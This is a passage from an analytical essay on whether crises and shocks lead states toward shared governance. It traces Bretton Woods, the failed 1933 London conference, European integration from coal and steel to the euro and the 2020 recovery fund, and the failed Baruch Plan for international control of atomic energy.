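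British and American experts settled most of the details before 44 governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Governments would fix their currencies against the dollar, with the dollar fixed to gold at $35 an ounce. A new International Monetary Fund would lend to countries in difficulty and supervise large changes in exchange rates, and what became the World Bank would lend for reconstruction and development. Daunton thinks the conference succeeded partly because it dealt with money and left the more divisive subject of trade for later. The war had also helped by shutting down the normal monetary system, which left fewer obstacles to reform.

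The Fund had some authority over its members, but not enough to constrain the strongest. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold without consulting the Fund, and the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed within two years. The Fund survived as a lender and adviser.

Ikenberry's theory explains the economic institutions and NATO better than the Security Council, because his claim about 1945 concerns the industrial democracies, and the Soviet Union was not one. He accepts that fear of the Soviet Union also held the democracies together, which makes the effect of the institutions hard to measure during the Cold War. The best evidence for his theory was that the democracies stayed together in the 1990s, after that threat had gone. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he returned to the argument after the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the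 Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. American withdrawals from international bodies have since made the United States look less tightly bound by institutions than the theory suggests.

### The crisis that broke cooperation

The Great Depression was also a worldwide shock, and governments responded by turning against one another. The United States raised its import duties in June 1930 with the Smoot-Hawley tariff, and other countries retaliated. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2022) found that American exports to the retaliating countries fell by 28 to 32 per cent. A working-paper version also found that exports to countries that had protested against the tariff fell by 15 to 22 per cent.

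When the failing bank Barings threatened Britain's gold reserve in 1890, France's central bank supplied the Bank of England with £3 million in gold. But when Austria needed a large emergency loan to save its banking system in 1931, France blocked it because Austria was planning a customs union with Germany. Eichengreen (2011), in *International Policy Coordination*, compares many such episodes and finds that governments cooperate most easily on technical questions, through standing institutions, when relations are friendly, and when they want to preserve a system they already have. A crisis can help in the last case by showing governments what they could lose, but by 1933 there was hardly any international monetary system left to preserve.

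Delegates from 66 countries met in London that June to look for a way out of the Depression. Experts had prepared an agenda, but the main governments had no common plan. France wanted to keep the gold standard and thought other countries should return to it. Britain had left gold in 1931 and credited its recovery to a cheaper pound and lower tariffs within its empire. It also brought up its war debts, which the American Congress refused to reduce. Hitler's government wanted to protect its freedom to rearm. The American delegation included both free traders and supporters of cheap money, because Roosevelt had not yet chosen between them.

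On 3 July Roosevelt rejected an agreement to stabilise currencies. According to the Office of the Historian's *New Deal Trade Policy*, he said that a sound economy at home mattered more to a country's prosperity than the external value of its currency. The conference ended later that month, having achieved almost nothing. Daunton and Eichengreen doubt that it would have succeeded even without his rejection, because the governments already disagreed so widely.

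Smaller agreements worked better. In 1934 Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad, and Roosevelt's government had made deals with 19 countries by 1939. Britain, France and the United States agreed informally in 1936 to keep their currencies stable. The designers of Bretton Woods built on the currency agreement, and the tariff deals became the model for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. So part of the order after the Second World War came from small agreements that governments had made in peacetime.

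Three differences help to explain why 1945 turned out so unlike 1933, and 1919 falls between them.

| | 1919 | 1933 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant victor | United States strong, but Britain and France shared the victory | None; the largest economy was deep in a slump | United States far ahead of its allies |
| Ready plan | Several drafts, merged in Paris | An agenda without agreed answers | Main terms settled by a few governments beforehand |
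| Opponents | Able to block the treaty in the US Senate | In power in several capitals | Beaten in war abroad and discredited in Congress |
| Result | A League without the United States | No agreement | United Nations, Monetary Fund and World Bank |

Congress had changed most. Roosevelt's officials consulted senators of both parties while drafting the UN Charter, and the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2. By then few Americans believed that staying out of the League had kept them safe.

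Even these advantages did not guarantee success. After the war the United States led negotiations for an International Trade Organisation, and governments agreed on its charter at Havana in 1948. Poorer countries had won the right to protect their industries, American business disliked the result, and Congress never approved the charter. The war and American dominance had led to a monetary institution, but for trade they led only to the provisional tariff agreement.

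### The crises that founded nothing

A historian who works backwards from the United Nations will always find a war, but choosing cases by their outcome creates selection bias because it leaves out the shocks that led to nothing. Suppose that 40 of the last 200 years contained a great shock, and that states founded new global bodies in 4 of those years and in 2 of the 160 quiet years. Two thirds of the founding years would then have had a shock, but 90 per cent of the years with a shock would have had no founding. A founding would still be eight times as likely in a year with a shock (10 per cent against 1.25), so crises could still matter, but the next one would probably not produce a world authority.

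Nobody has a complete list of cases, but it is easy to find disasters that did not produce a new order. The wars that ended in 1648 and 1713, which are on Ikenberry's own list of great turning points, created no standing body to keep the peace. Neither did the Seven Years' War, which European powers fought on several continents. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed tens of millions of people, but it did not lead governments to give a common body any authority over their health policies. States have also founded lasting organisations without a disaster, including the telegraph union of 1865 and the postal union of 1874. The Franco-Prussian War delayed the postal union's founding conference. However, governments gave up little power to join these bodies, which handled messages and mail.

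The link with war looks stronger for cooperation on security. Humphreys cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's claim that concerts of great powers "occur after, and only after, a major war fought to contain a potential hegemon", and points out that this seems to rule out building one to prevent such a war. If Jervis is right, the route that led to the Concert and the Security Council has become far more dangerous, because a great war today could destroy the victor along with the defeated. In 1945 the United States could offer its allies money, food and protection because the fighting had left its own factories untouched. After a nuclear war, there might be no state able to do the same.

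## Can small steps of cooperation add up to common government?

At the conferences of 1944 and 1945, governments designed global organisations within months but left the strongest members free to ignore them. Western European governments moved more slowly, starting in 1951 when six of them pooled control of coal and steel. After seven decades of further treaties, the European Union has 27 members, 21 of which share a currency, and its laws override national ones. Europe is the best available test of gradual cooperation because no other group of independent states has transferred so much authority to shared institutions without conquest or a merger.

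### Mitrany's agencies and Haas's spillover

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, set out the idea behind this route in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. He thought governments would not sign away their sovereignty in a single constitution, but might let an international agency run railways or fight a disease if it did the job better. Each agency would have whatever members and powers its task required. As people came to depend on these agencies, frontiers would matter less and governments would have less to fight over. This theory became known as functionalism. Mitrany distrusted regional unions because he feared they would turn into larger rival states.

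The American political scientist Ernst Haas also envisaged cooperation growing in small steps, but within a single region. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, explain that Haas relied on elites, whereas Mitrany had relied on popular support. His central idea was "spillover", in which a common policy in one field creates pressure for a common policy in another. For example, a common market in steel cannot work properly if national railways charge foreign firms more to carry their coal, so governments come under pressure to agree on transport too. Companies and trade unions that gain from the common market start to lobby the new institutions for further integration. Officials in those institutions also want wider powers, and they can broker deals in which each government gives way on one subject and gains on another.

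In 1958 Haas believed this process would be automatic. He expected a European political community to emerge within the twelve years governments had allowed for completing their common market. By the mid-1970s he was calling his theory obsolete.

### Coal, steel and a European army

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Jean Monnet, the head of France's planning office, had drafted the proposal. The Allies were about to give up control of German heavy industry, and France wanted to keep Germany from using it to dominate its neighbours or rearm. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the authority in April 1951.

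On paper, governments gave the High Authority considerable power. It could fine companies, forbid cartels and tax coal and steel production. In a "manifest crisis" it could impose production quotas if the governments agreed. But Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, found that governments and firms regularly ignored the rules. Governments subsidised their own producers, and firms sold at prices that differed from the ones they had to publish. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were breaking its price rules and tried to allow deviations of up to 2.5 per cent, but the Community's court annulled the change. When coal prices collapsed in 1959, the High Authority asked for crisis powers, but France, Germany and Italy refused.

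Spillover did not work well either. Railways kept charging discriminatory rates, and governments turned down a proposed transport community. Governments did approve compulsory quotas at the start of the 1980s, during a long steel slump, and these covered about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg think one reason was that the treaty would expire in 2002, so governments could transfer the power without fear of losing it for good. This is awkward for the gradual route, which relies on each step leading to another. However, the Community did reassure Germany's neighbours, and its institutions became the model for later treaties.

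The six governments also tried to pool their armies. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe. France proposed placing them in a European army, and in May 1952 the six signed a treaty for a defence community with a common budget and institutions. Four parliaments had approved it by the summer of 1954. By then Stalin was dead, the Korean War was over, and the fear that had produced the treaty had faded. French Gaullists did not want to lose the national army, Communists opposed German rearmament, and on 30 August the National Assembly shelved the treaty by 319 votes to 264. West Germany joined NATO the next year, which fits Parent's view that states will choose an alliance over a union if an alliance is enough.

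### From a customs union to a currency

The six turned back to economics. The Treaty of Rome, signed in March 1957, created the European Economic Community, whose members gave up separate tariffs and trade policies and agreed to manage farm prices together. They completed their customs union in 1968, eighteen months early. But as Alter and Steinberg point out, the six gave the new executive, the European Commission, weaker powers than the High Authority had. The Commission could take a disobedient government to court, but the court could only declare that the government had broken the treaty.

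In 1965 the Commission proposed that the Community should keep customs duties as its own income and that its parliament should have more control over the budget. The treaty also provided for majority voting on many subjects from January 1966. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, objected to both changes and withdrew his representative from the Community's main meetings for seven months, in what became known as the empty chair crisis. The six members settled it at Luxembourg by agreeing to seek unanimity whenever a member had very important interests at stake. France insisted that talks should continue until everyone agreed, but the other five did not accept this. In practice, one leader's opposition had kept majority voting rare for most of the next twenty years, even though the treaty already provided for it.

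Judges were also moving authority to the Community in the same period, with much less publicity. In 1963 the Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch importer could rely on the Treaty of Rome in a Dutch court to challenge a Dutch customs duty. A year later, in a case over a Milan lawyer's small electricity bill, it ruled that Community law overrides conflicting national law, although the treaty did not say so. The ruling took effect because national judges referred questions to the Court and applied its answers, and a government finds it much harder to defy its own judges than a foreign court. Community law now applied directly to individuals, as federal law did in the American union. But the Court has no police, and its supremacy lasts only as long as national judges accept it. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow the Court of Justice's ruling on the European Central Bank's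 bond purchases.

Majority voting finally became normal after the Single European Act of 1986. The governments wanted to remove the remaining barriers to trade by the end of 1992, and the Commission had listed about 300 measures this would require. A single veto could have stopped any of them. Even Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, accepted majority votes on most single-market laws, because other countries' vetoes were keeping their markets closed to British firms. The Act is the strongest European case for the gradual route, because no sudden shock or emergency came before it. Growth had been slow for a decade, and governments were worried about American and Japanese competition.

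The single market then created pressure for a single currency, a link also traced by IAI (2013), an Italian research institute. Most members had kept their exchange rates within narrow bands since 1979. As part of the single market they agreed to let money cross their borders freely, and most controls ended in July 1990. But a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money and its own interest rate all at once. Suppose that German banks pay 8 per cent and France cuts its rate to 5 per cent to reduce unemployment. Savers sell francs to move their money to Germany, until France raises its rate again or lets the franc fall. In September 1992 such pressure forced Britain and Italy out of the exchange-rate system. Governments could let their currencies float, which might disrupt the new market, or share one central bank. Eleven chose a shared bank, which set a single interest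 rate for them all from January 1999.

This comes close to Haas's spillover, but the pressure did not determine the outcome, since Britain, Sweden and Denmark had also opened their borders to money and kept their own currencies. The shock of German unification also helped. A committee led by the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, had published a detailed plan for monetary union in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. After it fell, France pressed for the currency as a way to tie a united Germany to its neighbours, and Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed to a timetable at Maastricht in 1991. The plan gave the governments something to sign, but they might have shelved it if Germany had not united.

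### Failing forward

Monnet wrote in his memoirs that Europe "will be forged in crises" and will be the sum of the solutions to them. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward?*, explain how this could happen. Governments that want different things settle on whatever the most reluctant of them will accept, so the institutions they create have gaps. These gaps later cause a crisis or make one worse. The governments then agree on another minimal reform, which deepens integration but leaves new gaps. In this account, each reform results from hard bargaining between governments, and Haas's pressures explain why the reforms add up over time.

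Jones and colleagues based the argument on the euro. The euro area had one central bank but no common budget large enough to help a country in a slump, and each government still supervised and rescued its own banks. Good Authority's *Is Europe failing or is it failing forward?* notes that politicians had guarded this power, since friendly banks could give cheap loans to favoured industries. The American financial crisis exposed the weakness of this arrangement. When Spain borrowed to save its banks, investors began to doubt the government's own debt. Spanish banks held a lot of that debt, so these doubts weakened them further.

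Governments first tried to contain the damage with loans. In May 2010 they and the International Monetary Fund promised Greece €110 billion, and the euro countries set up a temporary fund that could lend up to €440 billion to others. A permanent fund with a capacity of €500 billion followed in 2012. The loans required spending cuts and tax rises, and the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter. In June 2012 leaders agreed to transfer real authority to the European Central Bank by making it the supervisor of banks, and it began supervising the largest ones in November 2014. The panic ended after the Bank announced in 2012 that it was ready to buy the bonds of governments in trouble, which it has never had to do under that scheme.

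The euro crisis fits the cycle well, including the gaps in the reforms. VoxEU's *Eurozone's Zeno paradox and how to solve it* compares the reforms to a runner who keeps covering half of the remaining distance and never arrives. Euro members still have no common insurance for bank deposits. The pressure to finish the reforms ended with the emergency, and Guttenberg (2025) saw little or no progress on the euro's design over the previous five years.

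Other crises have pushed governments apart. In 1970 European governments had a plan for monetary union within ten years, but the currency turmoil of 1971 and the oil shock of 1973 wrecked it. In a second article with the same title, Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) expect a crisis to lead to deeper integration when it affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of what they have built. The other conditions are that European institutions already hold some, but not all, of the power over the subject, and that going back would be difficult. In the early 1970s retreat was easy because each country still had its own currency. By 2015 Greece would have had to create a new currency in the middle of a bank run to leave the euro, and it accepted further austerity instead.

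The last condition implies that much of what crises achieve depends on earlier gradual cooperation. A crisis pushes governments toward closer cooperation if their earlier agreements have made it damaging to retreat, but the same crisis may drive apart states with few ties, as the Depression did in the 1930s. The theory is still hard to refute. Jones and colleagues admit that there may be no objective standard for a "complete" institution, so nearly any reform that later runs into trouble can count as failing forward.

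### The joint borrowing of 2020

Northern governments had rejected common European debt throughout the euro crisis. In July 2020, four months after the first lockdowns, all 27 governments agreed to let the Commission borrow up to €750 billion for a recovery fund, €390 billion of it for grants and €360 billion for loans. Italy and Spain, which the pandemic had hit early and hard, were due to receive the most. The Union must repay the debt by 2058.

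Commentators compared the deal with the American federal government's takeover of the states' war debts in 1790, but the resemblance is limited. The American government could pay the debts from its own customs duties. The European Union did not take over its members' existing debts, and it depends mainly on their contributions to repay the new ones. The fund was also modest, at about 5 per cent of the Union's annual output in total, and the grants, spread over six years, came to about half of one per cent a year. The Union's regular budget is about 1 per cent of output, while the American federal government spends more than 20 per cent. The fund makes its last payments at the end of 2026.

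Jones and colleagues report in their 2021 article that researchers disagree about whether the fund fits the theory. Martin Rhodes argues that "failing" is the wrong word, because governments did far more than the most reluctant members wanted. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia reply that governments had their best chance ever to give the euro a proper common budget, and settled for something too small and officially temporary. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fund doesn't fit the first half of the cycle, because a half-finished European institution did not cause the virus. The euro's gaps mattered only because they made it dangerous for heavily indebted members to borrow alone.

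Not every step in Europe followed a crisis, and most of the designs were older than the event that put them into practice.

| Step | What came just before | Source of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel, 1951 | Allied plans to free German industry | Monnet's planning office |
| Defence community, signed 1952, rejected 1954 | Korean War | French plan of 1950 |
| Economic Community, 1957 | No single shock | Dutch proposals for a customs union |
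| Single European Act, 1986 | Slow growth | Commission's list of 1985 |
| Euro, agreed in 1991 | German unification | Delors committee, April 1989 |
| Banking union, 2012 | Euro crisis | Older ideas for European supervision |
| Recovery fund, 2020 | Pandemic | Euro-crisis proposals for common bonds |

Governments opened their markets to one another in fairly calm years but pooled large sums of money only in emergencies. A likely reason is that market rules cost governments little and please exporters, while shared debt has obvious losers, who agree to it only when they fear something worse.

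### When voters refuse

Haas and his followers paid little attention to public opinion. They thought people would go along with integration as long as it made them richer, which later writers called a "permissive consensus". In 2009 the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued that this had turned into a "constraining dissensus". As the Union gained power over matters such as money and migration, more people noticed it, and parties began to fight elections over it. Voters often cared more about national identity than about economic gain, which left their leaders less room to compromise. If this is right, spillover provokes resistance, because each transfer of power makes the next one more visible.

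The fate of the European constitution supports them. Governments signed it in 2004 without an emergency to prompt them. The constitution would have simplified majority voting, created a foreign minister and written the supremacy of European law into a treaty. In 2005 about 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it. The governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, without the word "constitution" or the article on supremacy. This time only Ireland put the treaty to voters, who rejected it in 2008 and approved it in 2009. Since then leaders have avoided major treaty changes. They created the permanent rescue fund of 2012 by an agreement outside the Union's legal framework, and based the recovery fund on existing treaty articles. This allows integration to continue, but it gives critics grounds to say that it proceeds without asking the public.

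Britain went further in June 2016, when 52 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union. In a study that Jones and colleagues discuss, Lisa Conant traces part of the backlash to the kind of process Haas described. The rules on the rights of European citizens living in other member states were incomplete, so people went to court, and judges extended the rights. The Leave campaign then used these rulings to argue that Britain had lost control. Britain could leave more easily than Greece because it had kept the pound.

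Jones and colleagues warned in 2016 that governing by repeated rescue was eroding public support. Five years later they acknowledged that support for the Union and the euro had recovered after the crises, which at least partly contradicts their warning and that of Hooghe and Marks. No member other than Britain has left the Union. Resistance has slowed European integration and changed its form but has not so far reversed it.

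### Defence loans and Greenland

Turchin and Gavrilets wrote in 2009 that the end of the Soviet threat had removed the pressure that kept Europe's governments together, and that 27 members might be too many for a body that relies on consensus. The first claim fits poorly with the dates, since members agreed on the euro in the same month the Soviet Union broke up. But an outside enemy does seem to matter for defence. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and doubts about American protection after Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 led governments to take steps they had long resisted.

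In May 2025 EU governments agreed that the Commission would borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to members for weapons, most of which they would have to buy jointly. In December they agreed to borrow another €90 billion for Ukraine, with Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia exempt from the cost. These sums are large for a Union that had almost no role in defence ten years earlier, but the governments gave it authority only over borrowing and purchasing. Each government still owns its weapons and commands its own troops, so the Union has less military authority than the 1952 treaty would have created.

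The dispute over Greenland showed how uneven the European Union's powers are. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that left the European Community in 1985. In January 2026 Trump, who wanted to annex it, threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had supported Denmark. International Relations Review's *The United States of Europe* (2026) describes how Hungary declined to condemn his threats and called the quarrel a "bilateral matter" between Washington and Copenhagen. A common foreign policy position needs every member's agreement, so one government can block it, but a qualified majority can approve trade retaliation against economic blackmail. The Union had not used that power when Trump dropped the tariff threat later that month, and a trade war would have cost some members more than others. The Union's treaty also obliges members to help one that is attacked,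 but each decides what help to send, as in an ordinary alliance.

The article concludes that Europe should become a federation. It quotes Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who called in 2026 for a move from "confederation to federation". A federal government could have given Trump a single response, but it would not have replaced the American intelligence, missile defences and nuclear weapons on which most European armies still rely. A federation would also need the approval of voters who rejected a much weaker constitution in 2005.

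### Could the rest of the world do the same?

Haas asked in *International Integration* (1961) whether Europe's methods could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations. East Africa soon provided a test. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania already shared a railway, an airline, a postal service and a customs union, much as Mitrany would have wished, when they formed the East African Community in 1967. These shared services did not hold the Community together when the governments quarrelled. Tanzania and Uganda thought Kenya was taking most of the gains, and Tanzania's president refused to meet Idi Amin, who had seized power in Uganda. The Community collapsed in 1977.

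At the global level, technical agencies have had even longer to produce spillover. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, has created no noticeable demand for a common government. The World Trade Organization came closer to the European model, with an appeals body whose rulings bound members. But the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and the body stopped working in December 2019.

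Niemann and Schmitter accept that Haas's theory assumes fairly rich and varied economies under democratic governments. One reason is that European law works because independent national judges apply it against their own governments, which judges in a dictatorship cannot safely do. Even the European Union struggles when a member's democracy weakens. Emmons and Pavone, whom Jones and colleagues cite, found that the Union "failed to fail forward" when the governments of Hungary and Poland attacked the independence of their courts, because politicians who opposed stronger action kept finding reasons to delay. A global union would include dozens of such governments from the start.

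Unanimous agreement also becomes harder as the number of members grows. Suppose that each government has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposed treaty, independently of the others. All of them would accept it 74 per cent of the time in a group of six and 25 per cent of the time in a group of 27. In a group of 193, the chance would be about one in 20,000. Real governments bargain and offer one another concessions, so the true odds are better, but every additional veto lowers them. Majority voting would solve the problem, but states would first have to agree unanimously to adopt it, and agree on how to weight the votes. European Union laws passed by qualified majority need the support of countries with 65 per cent of the Union's people. If a world body counted population in the same way, the United States would have about 4 per cent of the total.

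Europe's union could start with a few countries, admit others once they met its conditions, and continue after Britain left. A world order could start the same way, with a club of democracies, but like Streit's proposed Atlantic union, it would eventually need to bring in the rivals with the most reason to stay out.

Above all, American troops and nuclear weapons protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union and reassured France and the smaller countries about a rearmed Germany. Western Europe's governments could therefore pool control over steel, farm prices and money while leaving the hardest subject, armed force, to NATO. The world as a whole has no outside protector, so its strongest states would have to trust one another with their safety at an early stage, a step Europe's governments have avoided since 1954.

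## Did the atomic bomb lead states to accept a common authority?

Unlike Western Europe's governments in the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union had no outside protector in 1946, and they had to negotiate about atomic weapons directly. The circumstances were close to what Bostrom had in mind when he wrote that a catastrophe might speed up the creation of a singleton. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed more than 100,000 people, and a war in which both sides had such bombs would kill far more. Less than a year after the bombings, the American government proposed that an international body take over the most dangerous nuclear work in every country, including the United States.

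### The campaign for a world state

In November 1945 Albert Einstein proposed in *The Atlantic* that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government with power over all military matters, and that the Americans entrust it with the secret of the bomb. Other supporters of world government included Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, and the columnist Dorothy Thompson. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), they supported it less out of idealism than because they believed only a world state could prevent a third world war.

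The campaigners disagreed about how much power a world government would need. The United World Federalists, the largest American group, wanted a federation that could do little except prevent war. It would leave countries only the forces they needed for internal order and enforce its laws on individuals, as the American constitution of 1787 did, so it could arrest a general without attacking his country. A committee under Hutchins thought peace would not last without justice. Its 1948 draft constitution gave a "Federal Republic of the World" power over taxes, money and trade as well as weapons, with one elected delegate for every million people.

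These ideas had support among the public and in Congress. In an American poll of August 1946, 54 per cent wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled the armed forces of every country, including the United States, and 24 per cent were against. By 1949 more than a hundred members of Congress had sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American policy, and a Senate subcommittee was still considering such motions in 1950.

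*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the end of the movement's hopes to late 1946, when the talks on nuclear control failed. No state would trust a world government while other states had atomic bombs or could soon build them. The campaign kept growing for more than two years afterward, until the Cold War and then the Korean War ended it as a political force. It never had a counterpart in the Soviet bloc, and a federation without the Soviet Union would have been an alliance against it.

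### An international owner for uranium

American officials worked on the narrower problem of how to stop any state from secretly making bombs. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, gave the task to a committee under Dean Acheson, who was his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led its technical advisers. The committee finished its report in March.

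The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would not work. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, so an inspector would have to guess the intentions of engineers who were doing permitted work. The report therefore proposed that no state should do dangerous nuclear work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium mines, refine the ore and run the plants that made bomb material. A national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also do research, including on weapons.

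States could still run nuclear power stations under licence and inspection. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised this idea as impractical, and the report conceded that a state could remove the added isotope with enough effort. The report also left open whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or hand them to the United Nations.

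The advisers could not guarantee that states would keep the agreement, so they planned for its collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that if governments seized the plants on their own soil, none would gain a large lead. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations, the plan would have bound states more tightly than the United Nations Charter did. It would have given the Authority a monopoly over one technology, but no general power over taxes or territory.

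### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told its members that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had kept the Authority but changed the plan in three ways.

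Baruch's first change was to call for swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and for an end to the great powers' veto in atomic matters, so that none of them could protect a violator. He also left mining and refining to private companies and limited the Authority's ownership to the most dangerous work. Finally, he wanted the process to begin with a survey of each country's uranium. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

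Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw that this order required the Soviet Union to give up two bargaining advantages before the Americans decided whether to continue. The Americans did not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium the country had. Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. He was right that a veto could not stop them, but it still had some value for the Soviet Union. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, and without a veto they could have authorized an American attack under international law.

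The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan on 19 June. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm first, with no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everybody understood the abstentions as a refusal, since the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued without agreement until 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

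### Could better diplomacy have saved the plan?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. American policymaking was poor. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He kept the facts behind his estimate secret, so few people could challenge it. News of a Soviet spy ring turned the public against cooperation in early 1946. Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed officials would have reached an agreement. The original plan suggests they are right, since it too would have had the United States give up its bombs last.

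Mistrust was a deeper cause. The two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. His recollection is useful but not conclusive, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone used it. They refused, so nobody knows whether earlier talks would have helped, though Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

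Even if the two governments had been less hostile, they would have struggled over who should move first, because they had different things to give up and could not exchange equal steps. The Soviet Union's main protection was secrecy, which it could never recover once it had shown foreigners where its plants were. The United States, by contrast, could dismantle its bombs and still know how to make more.

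Inspection raised the same problem more acutely. Inspectors who could see enough to reassure the United States would also have given it a list of targets, which American planners badly needed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. More recent events show that the Soviet fear had some basis. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants at Natanz and Fordow that international inspectors had visited for years, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with them. Western intelligence had known about both sites anyway, but that may not reassure a government deciding whether to admit inspectors.

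### Why the United States did not impose an order by force

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use them while it could. Several American generals favoured a preventive war. Burnham, who had predicted either a nuclear world empire or ruin, proposed subverting the Soviet state and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. The military writer George Eliot suggested in 1949 making Moscow choose between the Baruch Plan and atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war, and one audience member remembered him recommending an attack.

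The American atomic monopoly was much weaker than it looked. In January 1946 one military plan assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the United States had about seven. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, with too few crews and aircraft to deliver them. A lack of intelligence also made it hard to choose targets. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers on the European continent. Planners expected a strike to lead to a general war in which the Soviet Union would occupy much of Europe for at least a year.

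The public also wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought a surprise attack was against American principles. American leaders expected their monopoly to last a long time, so they saw no urgent need for a strike. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike might have become a realistic option if those leaders had known how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb and where its plants were.

A successful strike would have delayed the Soviet bomb, but would not by itself have founded a world order. To stop the Soviet Union from restarting its program, the United States would have had to occupy the country or keep bombing it, and it had neither the army nor the public support to do so. Its lead therefore fell short of a decisive strategic advantage. Moral restraint may have mattered too, but we cannot tell how much, because the United States never had to decide whether to use an advantage that was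 clearly decisive.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

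Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 but had got stuck on underground tests, which distant instruments could confuse with earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out. The Americans and British had offered such a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis probably helped change Khrushchev's mind, although his quarrel with China also gave him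 a reason to settle with the West.

Neither agreement created an authority above the two governments. The hotline gave them a way to talk, and each could leave the test ban on three months' notice. They carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the ban, by testing underground.

### Inspectors, suppliers and a treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a speech President Eisenhower gave in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Eisenhower had wanted governments to give the Agency part of their uranium for peaceful use around the world, but they never handed over much. The Agency instead promoted nuclear power and inspected the plants that governments agreed to open to it.

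Its inspections became widespread through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had proposed the idea in 1958, governments signed the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but had to pursue disarmament. All other members gave up the right to have them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

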